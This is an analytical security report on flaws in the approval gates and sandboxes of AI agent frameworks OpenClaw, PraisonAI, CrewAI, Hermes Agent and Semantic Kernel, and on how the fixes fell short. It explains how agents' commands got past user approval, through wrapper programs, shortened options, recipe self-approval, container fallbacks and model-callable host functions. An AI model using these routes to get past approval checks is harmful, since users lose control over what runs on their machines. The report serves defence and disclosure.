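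The changelog entry is one line in a list of 422 merged changes. The summary of security fixes near the top of the same release notes leaves it out, so a user who read only the summary would not have known that version 2026.6.9 fixed an approval flaw.

These are the six main cases, with the dates on which they first became public.

| Advisory | What went wrong | Public | Fixed in | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
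|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8 | Saved the wrapper instead of the program inside | 2 March | 2026.2.22 | 6.4 | none listed |
| GHSA-gwqp-86q6-w47g | Did not recognise two bundles as wrappers | 2 March | 2026.2.23 | none listed | 7.1 |
| GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q | Misread a wrapper's option | 3 March | 2026.2.23 | none listed | 5.7 |
| GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78 | Missed shortened option names | 27 February | 2026.2.23 | 8.8 or 9.9 | 8.7 |
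| GHSA-7ff8-xjh3-mgh6 | Matched a skill's program by name alone | 3 March | 2026.2.23 | 7.0 | none listed |
| GHSA-3fp5-v549-9v66 | Saved another wrapper instead of the program inside | 30 June | 2026.6.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

The scores rose from 6.4 for the first wrapper flaw to 8.8 for the last because the scorers assumed different attack conditions, so the rise doesn't show that the problem got worse. Both scorers assumed a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The February scorer assumed a difficult attack that required high privileges and an action by the user, while VulnCheck assumed an easy attack that required low privileges and no user action. The February scorer's answer on user action seems more accurate for both flaws, since somebody has to answer "always" before there is a saved approval to misuse.

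### Reading a command's identity from its text

In all six flaws, OpenClaw relied on a piece of text that did not always show what would run. It treated the first program named in a command as the one that mattered, or an option's spelling as enough to determine its meaning. In the skill case, it treated a file name as enough to identify a file. Each assumption holds for most commands, which is probably why ordinary use and testing did not expose the exceptions.

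Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), at Texas A&M University, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger set of cases in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. They classified 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of OpenClaw involved. The code that decides whether a command may run accounted for 77 of them (16.4 percent), fewer than the gateway (121) and the connections to messaging services (119). They attributed the concentration of advisories in that code to a single assumption, that software can identify a command for security purposes by analysing its text.

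The researchers examined three allowlist flaws that the maintainers patched between 22 and 24 February. The flaws involved the unrecognised bundles, the shortened options, and the way a shell joins text split across lines. The maintainers treated them as separate bugs and made a separate code change for each. The researchers regard them as one design fault, because in every case the shell or the program interpreted the text in a way that OpenClaw's own parsing missed. They also cite as evidence the new module that the maintainers had to write to handle the bundles. The original design was built for a fixed set of known wrappers and had no general way to analyse programs that start other programs.

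The June flaw supports this diagnosis. It had the cause the researchers describe, and it appeared after they had finished collecting advisories, in a wrapper they had not discussed.

Their proposed remedy is less convincing. They argue that the allowlist must interpret what a command will do, and that a longer list of forbidden items will not be enough. Yet two of their three concrete steps are to recognise the known bundles and to expand shortened options, both of which version 2026.2.23 already did. A checker that interprets commands still needs rules for how each program treats its arguments, and anyone can install a program those rules don't cover. Better interpretation would reduce these flaws but is unlikely to end them while an approval for one command can cover others.

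### Longer lists or fewer saved approvals

The advisories describe two ways to fix saved approvals. The maintainers can add the wrapper to the list of those whose inner program OpenClaw can identify, or OpenClaw can refuse to save an approval when it cannot identify that program.

A longer list is convenient because the user answers once, OpenClaw saves the right program, and later runs go ahead without interruption. But it has the same weakness as the list of script interpreters, and each omission can lead to another advisory. Refusal means some extra prompts for the user, but it ought to cover cases that nobody foresaw.

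In practice it did not, even though OpenClaw had both repairs from version 2026.2.22 onwards. The refusal applied only when OpenClaw recognised a command as a wrapper but could not look inside it. OpenClaw treated an unfamiliar wrapper as an ordinary program and saved it. By May, OpenClaw's documentation stated the rule that the software does not automatically save an entry for a command it cannot safely unwrap. The wrappers named on that page did not include the file-locking wrapper, and the rule did not prevent the June flaw.

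The later advisories therefore favour the list for handling wrappers. The March advisory calls its wrapper "unregistered", which implies that the fix is to register it, and the June change names a single tool. The refusal remained as a fallback, but neither fix appears to have extended it to programs that OpenClaw does not recognise.

The maintainers took the opposite approach with options, and the May documentation says that OpenClaw rejects unknown long options for safe programs. Refusal works better there because the safe programs are few and their options are known, whereas nobody can list every program that might start another. Each implementation still has to apply the rule correctly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53861* (2026), from 18 June, describes how the allowlist check in the Mac application missed commands supplied through combined options.

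OpenClaw could extend this refusal to unfamiliar wrappers by saving approval for a whole program only if it knew that the program did not start others, and otherwise saving approval for only the exact command. Its present rule goes further by tying a saved approval to exact arguments and a folder. Because the inner program is one of a wrapper's arguments, a command with a different inner program doesn't match the saved approval, even if OpenClaw doesn't recognize the outer program as a wrapper.

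This fix seems better than either of the earlier ones, but it gives up much of the convenience that led OpenClaw to save approvals. An agent that runs the same tests with one extra option will trigger a new prompt. Users can still write broader allowlist entries by hand, and those who tire of the prompts may allow a wrapper program with any arguments.

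## PraisonAI: one approval covering later calls, and a fix that missed a second path

PraisonAI's approvals covered too much because the framework recorded nothing about the command. This was a simpler failure than OpenClaw's, which sometimes saved overly broad approvals because it misidentified the program a command would start.

PraisonAI runs teams of agents that divide a job between them. Its developers call it "low-code", meaning that users can set up agents with little programming (Ecosyste.ms, *Security Advisories for PraisonAI in pypi*). It comes as several packages with separate version numbers. The praisonai package contains the command-line program and the servers, while praisonaiagents contains the agents and the code that requests approval.

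### Asking about tools rather than commands

PraisonAI decides whether to ask for approval based only on which tool the model has called, whereas Hermes Agent looks for dangerous patterns in the command. PraisonAI's documentation rates running shell commands, running code and stopping processes as critical risk, changing files as high, and fetching web pages as medium. All of these trigger a prompt by default. Developers can add their own functions to this list by giving each one a risk level, as PraisonAI's *Approval Module* explains.

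The prompt normally appears in the terminal and shows the tool's name, risk level and exact arguments, followed by the question "Do you want to execute this critical risk tool?" Users can also send the question to Slack or a second AI agent, or turn off prompts for every tool up to a chosen risk level.

Under this design, every shell command triggers a prompt, even one that only lists files, so the developers don't have to foresee every harmful command. This produces a lot of prompts, which may be why PraisonAI reused the user's earlier answers.

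### What the user approved and what PraisonAI stored

OSV's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026), published on 10 April, describes how PraisonAI remembered approvals. When a user approved a tool call, PraisonAI stored the tool's name and ran later calls to that tool without a prompt. All shell commands go through one tool, so a user who let the agent list the files in a folder had also approved every shell command the agent ran afterwards. The flaw later received the identifier CVE-2026-56074.

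The user had good reason to think a yes approved only the command shown. The prompt displayed one command, referred to "this" tool, and allowed only yes or no as an answer. PraisonAI treated that yes as "always". In OpenClaw's wrapper flaws, the user had at least chosen "always" and so expected some later calls to run without a prompt.

The approval lasted for the agent's whole run. PraisonAI had a function for clearing stored approvals, but the code that runs tools never called it. PraisonAI also gave each shell command a copy of all its environment variables, which often include passwords and the keys to paid services, so commands that skipped the prompt could read them.

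Approving a tool for a whole session is a flaw only if the user doesn't know about it. Someone supervising an agent for ten minutes might well prefer it. PraisonAI could have removed the deception, though not the risk, by making the prompt ask for approval of all shell commands in the session. PraisonAI's documentation elsewhere describes a prompt that at least lets the user choose between "Allow once" and "Always allow", which is saved as a rule for the project.

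The advisory proposes a different repair, in which PraisonAI would store a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, so a different command would bring up a new prompt. PraisonAI would also withhold environment variables whose names suggest they contain secrets. In the proposed code, however, the fingerprint applies only to tools rated critical. Deleting a file is rated high, so one approval would still cover later deletions.

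It is unclear whether the maintainers adopted this proposal. The public records list a fixed version but don't describe the change, and a page of PraisonAI's documentation includes the line "Once approved in a session, no re-prompt". The page may describe the software before the fix, or the line may refer only to identical calls. Anyone relying on approval for each command should test it on their own installation.

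Sources also disagree about which version contains the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-56074 Detail* (2026) gives it as 1.5.128, which the security company Wiz identifies as a version of praisonaiagents. OSV lists the fix for the same package as 4.5.128, which looks like a version of praisonai. Because praisonaiagents was still on 1.5, OSV counts its releases up to 1.5.145 as vulnerable. A scanner that uses this entry would keep warning users who had already installed the fix.

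The flaw has a medium severity score, 5.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.8 under CVSS 4.0. Both scores count only the loss of confidentiality, but an unapproved shell command can also change or delete files. If the scorers had also assumed a total loss of integrity and availability, the CVSS 3.1 score would be 7.8 (high). That seems closer to the harm a user faces when commands run without approval.

Two other flaws from the same period let PraisonAI run tools without asking the user for approval. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qwgj-rrpj-75xm* (2026), the web chat interface read the administrator's approval setting and then replaced it with automatic approval, even if the administrator had required manual approval. The security company Mondoo describes CVE-2026-40149, which let a caller add tools to the approval allowlist without logging in, unless the operator had set an access token. No token was set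 by default. Version 4.5.128 fixed this flaw. Storing approvals more precisely would not have helped in either case, because no user had approved anything.

### Four advisories about loading one file

PraisonAI users can define extra tools in a Python file. NVD's *CVE-2026-40287 Detail* (2026) explains that PraisonAI loaded any file with the expected name from the folder where it started, without asking the user. Loading a Python file runs its code, so starting PraisonAI inside a stranger's project could run the stranger's code. The approval gate offered no protection because the code ran while PraisonAI was still collecting its tools.

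The maintainers changed PraisonAI to load the file only if the operator had turned on a particular setting, and they added this check in two places. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026), published on 8 May, they missed a third place, in the code that lets a template replace the usual tools. That code could load a file even if the setting was off. Version 4.6.32 fixed this.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026), dated 29 May, describes another file that loaded code without the check. It also lists the earlier repairs, including one that came before CVE-2026-40287.

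| CVE | Listed fix | What the maintainers changed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40156 | 4.5.128 | Automatic loading in the code that finds tools |
| CVE-2026-40287 | 4.5.139 | Added the setting there and in the code that handles calls |
| CVE-2026-44334 | 4.6.32 | Extended the setting to templates that replace tools |
| CVE-2026-47398 | 4.6.40 | Two further places in the code that creates agents |

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) calls the change in 4.6.32 a "chokepoint refactor". The maintainers apparently wanted to send all loading through one guarded point, which is a better repair than copying the check into each place. But two calls in another file still bypassed it. A shared check protects only the code that uses it, so someone also has to search the project for every place that loads a file.

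### Testing the reported path and its sibling

Operators usually check a fix by repeating the original test to see whether it still succeeds. In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026), an independent researcher, asked whether that test could give the right answer about the reported path but the wrong impression of the framework. Garware tested the path in CVE-2026-40287 and the missed template path in three versions of PraisonAI, with local loading turned off.

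| Version | Reported path | Template path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

At 4.6.31, repeating the original test would have suggested that PraisonAI no longer loaded local code without permission. It still did so through templates.

A result of "no violation observed" is useful only if the test reached the relevant code. A test that crashes early or calls a function that no longer exists also loads nothing, so it could look like a successful fix. Garware therefore paired every test with a positive control, an authorized action that should succeed. With local loading turned on, each path had to load the file. If it did not, Garware recorded the result as inconclusive, whatever the other test had found. Garware also tried the procedure under fourteen conditions, twelve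 of them deliberately faulty, and each produced the expected verdict.

NVD lists 4.5.139 as the release that fixed CVE-2026-40287, but Garware inspected the packages that users download and found that the check first appeared in 4.5.140. Users who installed 4.5.139 were therefore still exposed on the path described in the record. They could have discovered this by running a test or reading the installed code, but not by comparing version numbers.

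Garware acknowledges that the study is small. The template path is its only example of two paths giving different results in the same version. The other five cases, from Langroid, Agno and CrewAI, each compare a single path before and after a fix, though the official record for one, a CrewAI flaw, lists no fixed version. Garware picked the cases by hand, and they cannot show how often fixes to agent frameworks miss a second path, although researchers have found many incomplete fixes in other software, such as the Linux kernel.

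Garware also called PraisonAI's loading functions directly, so the tests show how those functions behaved once called but do not reproduce the whole route from a web request to running code that the advisory for CVE-2026-44334 describes. Nobody has independently repeated the tests. This matters less for PraisonAI because the project had already acknowledged the missed path and fixed it in the version where Garware stopped seeing violations. The results confirm a known flaw and measure where the version labels were wrong.

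Garware describes the agent-creation code in the fourth advisory as still unfixed in November, but OpenCVE lists a fix in 4.6.40. Garware did not test that path and may have relied on the text from May, which calls the finding unfixed. OpenCVE's record is probably right because it names a version, though the problem with the fix listed for 4.5.139 makes that weaker evidence.

### A check that depended on streaming

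PraisonAI can package a workflow as a recipe, which lists the tools it needs. If any of those tools is dangerous, PraisonAI is supposed to refuse the recipe unless the caller explicitly allows such tools. GitLab's *GHSA-v847-hxxw-3pxg* (2026), dated 18 June, reports that PraisonAI applied this rule when running a recipe the ordinary way but not when streaming its output as the agents produced it. The streaming entry point loaded the recipe, confirmed that the necessary software was present, and ran it without checking for dangerous tools.

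The flaw, also numbered CVE-2026-56838, affected versions from 4.5.87 until 4.6.59 and has a score of 7.8. Streaming changes only how the output arrives, so users have no reason to expect it to change what a recipe is allowed to do.

According to the full report, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-693*, exploiting the flaw would require someone to run an untrusted recipe in streaming mode, or an operator to give less trusted users access to the streaming service. Whether a dangerous command then ran would depend on the recipe and on what the model did. The report does not claim that a stranger could take over a default installation from the internet.

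The author recommended that the maintainers put the checks in one shared function, so that developers could not forget them when adding another entry point, and add tests confirming that both existing entry points refuse the same recipe. Such tests take little effort to write, and a similar pair for tool loading would probably have caught the template path if someone had known it existed.

Applying the same check everywhere would still have left a gap. In GHSA-7qw2-w5rc-37x2, GitLab describes how the check read the list of tools in one of a recipe's files, while PraisonAI took the tools it used from another. PraisonAI also accepted approvals written in the second file, so a recipe's author could leave a dangerous tool off the first file's list and then approve it in the user's place. As with OpenClaw's wrappers, the framework ran a different description of the action from the one it had checked.

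### Why PraisonAI has so many advisories

Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* used GitHub's public database to analyse the 1,352 advisories for Python packages that GitHub reviewed in the first half of 2026. Safety, which sells vulnerability tracking, published the analysis. PraisonAI had 120 advisories, more than any other project, and 83 percent of them were rated high or critical. GitHub published 38 of these 120 on 18 June alone.

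Costa attributes the total to a systematic audit. Many of the advisories have the same structure, tracing an input through numbered lines of code to the operation it reaches. The streaming report also points to an audit, since its author labelled it candidate 12 and explained how it differed from candidate 11, as if working through a list. Costa could not tell whether researchers had used AI to find the flaws.

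The 38 advisories published in one day are weaker evidence. In GitHub's database, the streaming advisory has the same publication and review time, so the burst may partly reflect when GitHub's reviewers reached a group of reports, and it does not show that researchers found the 38 flaws together.

If an audit explains the count, other projects could have as many flaws that nobody has looked for. The LangChain packages, also widely used for building agents, had six advisories in the same period. Their code may be better, or it may have had less attention, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

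But an audit can only find flaws that exist, and PraisonAI's maintainers repeatedly fixed a flaw where it was reported and missed similar ones elsewhere. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Praisonaiagents package* includes a database flaw that the maintainers had fixed for one type of storage and left in nine others. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2908* (July 2026) describes an incomplete fix to the tools that PraisonAI lets outside programs call, which left a way to read files without logging in. Incomplete fixes also raise the number of advisories, because each missed place can lead to a new one, and the loading flaw alone led to four.

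Costa credits the maintainers for responding, noting that all 120 advisories list a fixed version. They do seem to have dealt with an unusual number of reports, but a listed version doesn't prove that the flaw was fixed. The original advisory for AgentOS, PraisonAI's web service for running agents, gave 4.5.128 as the fix for a missing login check. GitLab reported in a later advisory that in that version, and still in 4.6.57, anyone who could reach the service could send instructions to the agent without logging in.

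## CrewAI and Hermes Agent: protection that depends on where code runs

Protection in CrewAI and Hermes Agent has depended on which execution backend runs the code, whereas the route a request took through PraisonAI's code could determine whether a check applied.

Frameworks offer several backends because users want different things. An agent that runs commands on a developer's laptop can use the programs and logins already there. A container keeps most mistakes away from the laptop's files, a remote server may have more powerful hardware, and a cloud sandbox can be temporary. Hermes supports all of these. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration*, the user chooses one with a single entry in a settings file.

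This makes the backends look interchangeable. The agent takes the same requests whichever one the user picks, and the approval settings are in a different part of the file. A user who has turned on approval prompts could reasonably expect them to continue after moving from a laptop to a container, but in Hermes they stop. CrewAI had a different problem, in which developers who relied on a container could lose it without changing any setting.

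### When CrewAI could not find Docker

CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool was meant to run agents' Python code inside a Docker container. If it could not reach Docker, it ran the code in SandboxPython, a restricted environment that blocked a list of risky modules. The list omitted a module that lets Python call C functions, so code could escape the restrictions.

Suppose a shop's agent totals the day's sales each evening by writing and running a short script. The developer tests it with Docker running, so the script runs in a container. A month later, the computer restarts and Docker doesn't start up again. That evening the tool can't find Docker, so it runs the script in SandboxPython instead. The total is still correct, so nobody at the shop has any reason to suspect that the script ran outside a container.

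This is an example of failing open. The tool detected that Docker was unavailable and ran the code anyway, with weaker protection. A tool that failed closed would have returned an error, and the shop would have had no sales total until somebody restarted Docker. CrewAI's developers presumably added the fallback so that people without Docker could still use the tool.

Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata found this fallback and other flaws in CrewAI. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published them in late March in a vulnerability note, *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026). The note lists four CVEs, two of them for the fallback.

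| CVE | The flaw | The project's fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | The fallback sandbox let code call C functions | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2287 | The tool moved to the fallback sandbox if Docker was no longer running | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2285 | A tool for loading JSON data read files without checking their location | Added a shared check on file paths |
| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools fetched web addresses without checking them properly | Added a shared check on addresses |

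The fallback affected only developers who had turned on code execution for an agent or added the tool themselves. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* reports that all four flaws depend on the Code Interpreter. But the last two are in tools that load files and fetch pages, and CERT/CC attributes them to CrewAI's default configuration. Developers who had never turned on code execution should probably still have installed the fixes for those two.

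Both fallback flaws have critical scores, 9.6 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) and 9.8 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026). The first record classifies the weakness as an exposed dangerous function and the second as code injection. Neither uses CWE-636, the CWE entry for failing open, so a search for that type of weakness would miss both.

### Whether CrewAI's users knew

CrewAI's maintainers acknowledged that the module was missing from the blocklist. They also pointed out that their public documentation described the fallback, and advised users who needed strict isolation to make sure Docker was available.

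The CVE record for CVE-2026-2287 describes a failure to check properly that Docker was still running. The maintainers replied that the tool checked for Docker at the start of every run. If they are right, the problem was mainly what the tool did when that check failed. They conceded that users might expect Docker isolation throughout, and they called the fallback "silent".

Users could therefore have learned about the fallback from the documentation, but the running program didn't clearly notify them. Documentation is a weak defence here because a developer who has read about the fallback can confirm that Docker is running when the agent starts, but can't keep watching it for months. The tool already checked for Docker before each run, so it could have stopped or displayed a warning when Docker was unavailable.

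The maintainers at first planned to add the missing module to the blocklist, improve the warnings and consider an option to fail closed. That addition would have stopped the reported escape, but the sandbox would still have depended on a complete list of dangerous modules. An option to fail closed would have helped only the developers who turned it on, unless the maintainers made it the default.

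In a statement dated 20 May, they reported that they had eventually removed the whole tool, including the Docker sandbox and the fallback, and deprecated the setting that turned on code execution. They now direct developers to external sandboxes. Each developer who connects one has to decide what happens when that service is down, and a developer in a hurry could easily write the same fallback again.

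To fix the file and address flaws, the maintainers added shared checks to more than 20 tools. Developers can turn on a setting that allows unsafe paths again.

According to the same statement, which gives no version numbers, current releases fix all four flaws. The "Solution" section of CERT/CC's note still contains the older advice that no complete patch is available.

### Where Hermes asks for approval

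Hermes's developers chose to skip approval prompts in containers and documented the choice. Nous Research lists the following rules for commands that match a dangerous pattern.

| Backend | Where commands run | Is the user's machine isolated? | Does Hermes check for dangerous commands? | Default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The user's machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| SSH | A remote server | Yes, but the server is exposed | Yes | No |
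| Docker | A container | Yes, except for anything the user shares with it | No | No |
| Singularity | A container, often on a research cluster | Yes, with the same exception | No | No |
| Modal | A cloud sandbox | Yes | No | No |
| Daytona | A cloud container | Yes | No | No |
| Vercel Sandbox | A small virtual machine in the cloud | Yes | No | No |
| Sprites | A small virtual machine in the cloud | Yes | No | No |

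User-defined deny rules apply on every backend, so someone running Hermes in a container can block a command but can't require approval before it runs.

Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* explains that Hermes doesn't need to check for destructive commands inside a container because they can't harm the host. The main Hermes security documentation recommends container backends for production use and says this "eliminates the need for dangerous command approval entirely".

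Repeated approval requests cause fatigue, which is a good reason to have fewer of them. A July 2026 copy of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* argues that no list of dangerous patterns can be complete, because a shell offers so many ways to express the same action. According to the policy, the approval gate catches a cooperative model's mistakes but won't stop a hostile model.

Docker, the container software company, also favours letting agents run without prompts in a sandbox. It has a commercial interest in this advice, but its *YOLO Mode* sensibly calls for an isolated, disposable environment with limited access and no real secrets. Hermes skips its prompts in every container, including those that don't meet these conditions.

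### What a container can still reach

Hermes restricts its Docker containers by removing most special Linux privileges, limiting the number of processes, and by default passing in none of the host's environment variables. However, the containers have network access unless the user turns it off, and users can give them folders and credentials from the host. Nous Research warns that code in the container can read and leak those credentials.

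Users may not realise that a container holds their credentials. If a skill declares that it needs a key, and that key is set on the host, Hermes passes it into the container when the skill loads, even if the user hasn't added it to the list of forwarded credentials.

Suppose an agent prepares sales reports and its container holds the password to the company's customer database. The model misunderstands a request and tries to delete a table. With the local backend, Hermes would flag the command because its list of dangerous patterns includes deleting database tables. In the container, Hermes runs the command without checking it. The container protects the user's laptop, but the company still loses its customer records.

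The maintainers' argument is therefore right about the host but does not cover everything their prompts protect. Hermes also uses a pattern to flag web requests that would send out a credential. It skips this check in containers too, even though a container doesn't make a leaked password less harmful.

The rule for SSH is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Commands on a remote server can't directly damage the user's laptop either, but Hermes still checks them, presumably because the server has files worth protecting. A container that holds a project folder or a database password also has data worth protecting.

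By default, Hermes keeps one Docker container and reuses it for every session, so files and installed programs build up over time. A mistaken deletion could destroy weeks of work, even if the user had shared nothing from the host. A setting gives each session a fresh container instead, which would limit the damage to that session's work.

Hermes should follow the user's approval setting on every backend and let users turn off prompts for containers they consider expendable. Users would be interrupted more often, but they would decide which containers run without prompts.

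The current rule is easy to misunderstand, as the project's own guide shows. Its recommended "cautious" configuration sets approvals to manual, with the comment "See every flagged command yourself", but it also selects the Docker backend, where the same guide says Hermes skips dangerous-command checks. Anyone who copies this configuration won't be asked to approve dangerous shell commands, despite the comment.

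### What stays outside the container

According to Nous Research's *Hermes Docker Setup*, the whole Hermes agent can run in a Docker container, or it can run on the host and send only its commands to a container. In the second arrangement, plugins load on the host as part of the agent, with all of its privileges.

It is less clear where Hermes runs the scripts its model writes. The July policy lists the code-execution tool among the things that run on the host even when shell commands run in a container. But according to the configuration documentation, Hermes runs those scripts in the Docker container too. The software may have changed after July, or one of the accounts may be wrong. If the policy is right, a script could change files on the host while the user believes all of the agent's work happens in the container.

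The maintainers also give conflicting advice about production use. In the policy, they support isolating only the commands when the main worry is a destructive command or an unwanted file change. They recommend sandboxing the whole agent for production systems and for agents that read the open web or incoming email. In their security documentation, however, they recommend the Docker backend for production gateways, which receive messages from chat services. The policy seems safer to follow, since planted instructions can affect parts of the agent that never use the shell.

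The policy also contains a good argument for keeping the prompts. Nous Research describes the sandbox as the real boundary when the whole agent runs inside it, and the approval gate as an additional way to prevent accidents. Accidents can also happen when only the commands run in a container, but Hermes skips the prompts in that case.

### The April audit and the maintainers' position

In April 2026, an auditor using the name Anic888 posted a review of Hermes version 0.8.0 as a public issue on GitHub. According to Aurpay's *Hermes Agent Security Risks*, the auditor examined 812 Python files and reported four critical, nine high-severity and nine medium-severity flaws, but no malware or backdoors. One critical finding was that Hermes skipped every approval check on four container backends. The auditor argued that container isolation was not enough once users shared folders, forwarded credentials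 or allowed network access.

Aurpay sells cryptocurrency payment services and promotes them in the same article, so its account is not neutral. But the project's documentation confirms that Hermes skips the checks. The dispute is over whether this is a critical vulnerability or a design choice with known limits.

The other critical findings concerned unrestricted shell commands on the host, a file-reading tool that could open any file the user could, and saved skills that might carry planted instructions into later sessions. The maintainers have since blocked the tool from reading some credential files.

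The maintainers' answer comes from their general security policy, which does not mention the audit. A copy from about a week later, Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026), describes running commands on the host as "the documented default, not a vulnerability". It also excludes reports about the file-reading tool if a shell command could reach the same file.

That answers two of the critical findings, but the policy gave the maintainers less support on container prompts because it called the approval system "a core security boundary". If it was, the auditor had good reason to object that Hermes dropped it on most backends. Still, a "critical" rating seems too high for an installation whose container has no credentials, valuable data or network access. The rating is easier to justify for an installation that can change a company's live database.

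By the end of May the maintainers had changed their position. Open Agent AI Security (2026), in an analysis dated 31 May, quoted a policy under which the operating system is the only boundary against a hostile model. The July copy of the policy explicitly excludes the approval gate as a boundary. The new position is more consistent with skipping prompts in containers and more realistic about what pattern matching can do. Neither version of the policy links the change to the audit.

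The new policy also affects which flaws become public. In April, the maintainers counted prompt injection as a vulnerability if it led to a concrete bypass of the approval system. By July, they treated ways around the approval gate's patterns as ordinary bugs and issued no advisories for them. OpenClaw's maintainers also call approvals guardrails, but they publish advisories when a command gets past one. A small number of Hermes advisories is therefore weak evidence that its gate works better than OpenClaw's.

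CrewAI's maintainers acknowledged that the fallback was a vulnerability and removed the code. There is no such acknowledgment for CVE-2026-9350, a report of missing authorization in the command check used by Hermes's batch runner, and a CVE number does not show that the maintainers agreed with the report. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42906 · Nousresearch · Hermes-Agent* (2026) gives the reported vulnerability a score of 7.3 and records that the vendor did not respond when contacted.

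## Semantic Kernel: functions the model should not have been able to call

Semantic Kernel's sandbox failed to protect the host because the model could call a function that ran outside the sandbox. The sandbox itself ran where developers expected, whereas CrewAI could fall back to a weaker one.

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's library for building agents, with separate editions for Python and .NET. Microsoft's researchers found two critical flaws in it, and the maintainers released fixes in February 2026. Microsoft's *When Prompts Become Shells* (7 May 2026) explains both. In CVE-2026-25592, the model could call a function that only the developer's code should have called. In CVE-2026-26030, the developer meant the model to call the function, but the framework ran part of the model's input to it as code.

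### How a developer exposes a function

A model can't call a function in an application unless a developer exposes it. Microsoft's *Understand native plugins* explains that in C#, the main .NET language, the developer puts the label KernelFunction above the function and describes what it does. Python has an equivalent label, and according to Microsoft, when Semantic Kernel loads a Python file of tools, it adds every function with that label to a plugin, a bundle of functions the model can use.

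Suppose a dentist's office has an agent that reminds patients of their appointments. The developer gives the model a function that takes a phone number and a message and sends a text. The developer intends it for reminders, but the model can use it to send any message to any number. The developer could limit the recipients to patients by having the function take a patient's name and look up the number.

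Exposing a function therefore gives the model permission to call it, although the label looks more like documentation. The permission covers every input the model could supply, including any that an attacker causes it to supply. Microsoft advises developers to treat every input the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it.

In April 2025, Semantic Kernel's developers added a "missing" KernelFunction label to a function for downloading files from the sandbox, according to the release notes for .NET version 1.45.0, reproduced in NewReleases' *github microsoft/semantic-kernel dotnet-1.45.0*. Microsoft's researchers later called the label accidental, but somebody evidently added it on purpose, presumably without noticing what it would allow. The maintainers changed the same plugin's public interface a month later, according to Microsoft (2025), but the label stayed until 2026.

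Developers who used the plugin had not chosen to let the model call this function. It came with the framework, unlike the unexpected code in PraisonAI's tool-loading flaw, which came from the project folder. Developers would have had to inspect the plugin to learn that the model could call the function.

### A file helper outside the sandbox

The plugin lets an agent run Python code in Azure Container Apps, a Microsoft cloud service. Each session is isolated, with its own files, and its code can't access the machine that runs the application. Developers relied on this isolation, and Microsoft's researchers report no fault in it.

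But the results of that code often have to leave the sandbox. If a user asks for a sales chart, the code saves it in the sandbox, but the user wants it on their own computer. The plugin therefore has one helper function that downloads files from the sandbox and another that uploads files to it. Both run on the host and can access the same host files as the application.

In CVE-2026-25592, the model could call the download helper and choose where on the host to save the file, and the helper didn't check the location. Even without an attacker, the model could have saved the chart over the application's settings. An attacker who could influence the model could have written files to the host and, according to Microsoft, eventually run code there.

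A stronger sandbox would have made no difference, because a sandbox restricts only the code inside it. The model requested a file transfer without breaking out of the sandbox, and a trusted program on the host carried it out.

The upload helper had the reverse problem. It accepted any file path on the host, so the model could copy any file the application could read, including credentials, into the sandbox.

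The maintainers removed the label from the download function, so the model can no longer call it. Developers can still call it from their own code, but a new check works out the file's real location and blocks saving outside permitted folders. *CVE-2026-25592*, an entry in the security company Miggo's database, adds that uploads are now off until the developer turns them on, using a setting with "Dangerous" in its name, and lists the permitted folders.

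Removing the label is the stronger repair because it works even if the path check has a mistake. It also means an agent can no longer save its own chart without extra code from the developer, which seems acceptable because the developer usually knows which folder the charts belong in. But if a developer exposes a new function to the model that wraps the download function, the path check becomes the main protection again.

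In March, the maintainers tightened the default settings of another .NET plugin that downloads files, according to a copy of the project's commit list hosted by Morph. The list doesn't include a reason, but the maintainers may have been looking for similar functions elsewhere.

A later report, summarised in Positive Technologies' *Bypassing the CVE-2026-25592 Patch in Microsoft Semantic Kernel*, claims that the fix is incomplete in both Semantic Kernel and Microsoft's newer Agent Framework. However, the Semantic Kernel versions it names are older than the fix. Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly.

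### A search filter that ran as code

CVE-2026-26030 was a flaw in the Python edition's In-Memory Vector Store, which holds data in the application's memory and searches it by meaning. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the flaw with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search function with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel filters the list by city and then ranks the remaining hotels.

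Semantic Kernel built the filter by inserting the city into a line of Python and running it. If the model supplied code instead of a city, that code could run on the host with the application's access. The flaw affected only agents whose search function used this store with its default filter.

The maintainers had foreseen the danger. Before running the filter, Semantic Kernel checked that it was a single expression of the expected kind and rejected it if it contained any name on a list of dangerous names. It then ran the filter without Python's usual built-in functions. The list was incomplete, and the researchers got past all of these protections, but a developer who read the code could reasonably have trusted it.

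Version 1.39.4 reverses the approach by allowing a filter to contain only approved kinds of operation, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and to call only approved functions. The maintainers kept a list of forbidden names as an additional check. Semantic Kernel now rejects filters containing Python that the maintainers did not foresee, much as OpenClaw came to reject unknown options.

This is a sound repair, although Semantic Kernel apparently still turns the model's input into Python before checking it. Code that compared each hotel's city with the requested one would not need most of these checks, because it would never run the input.

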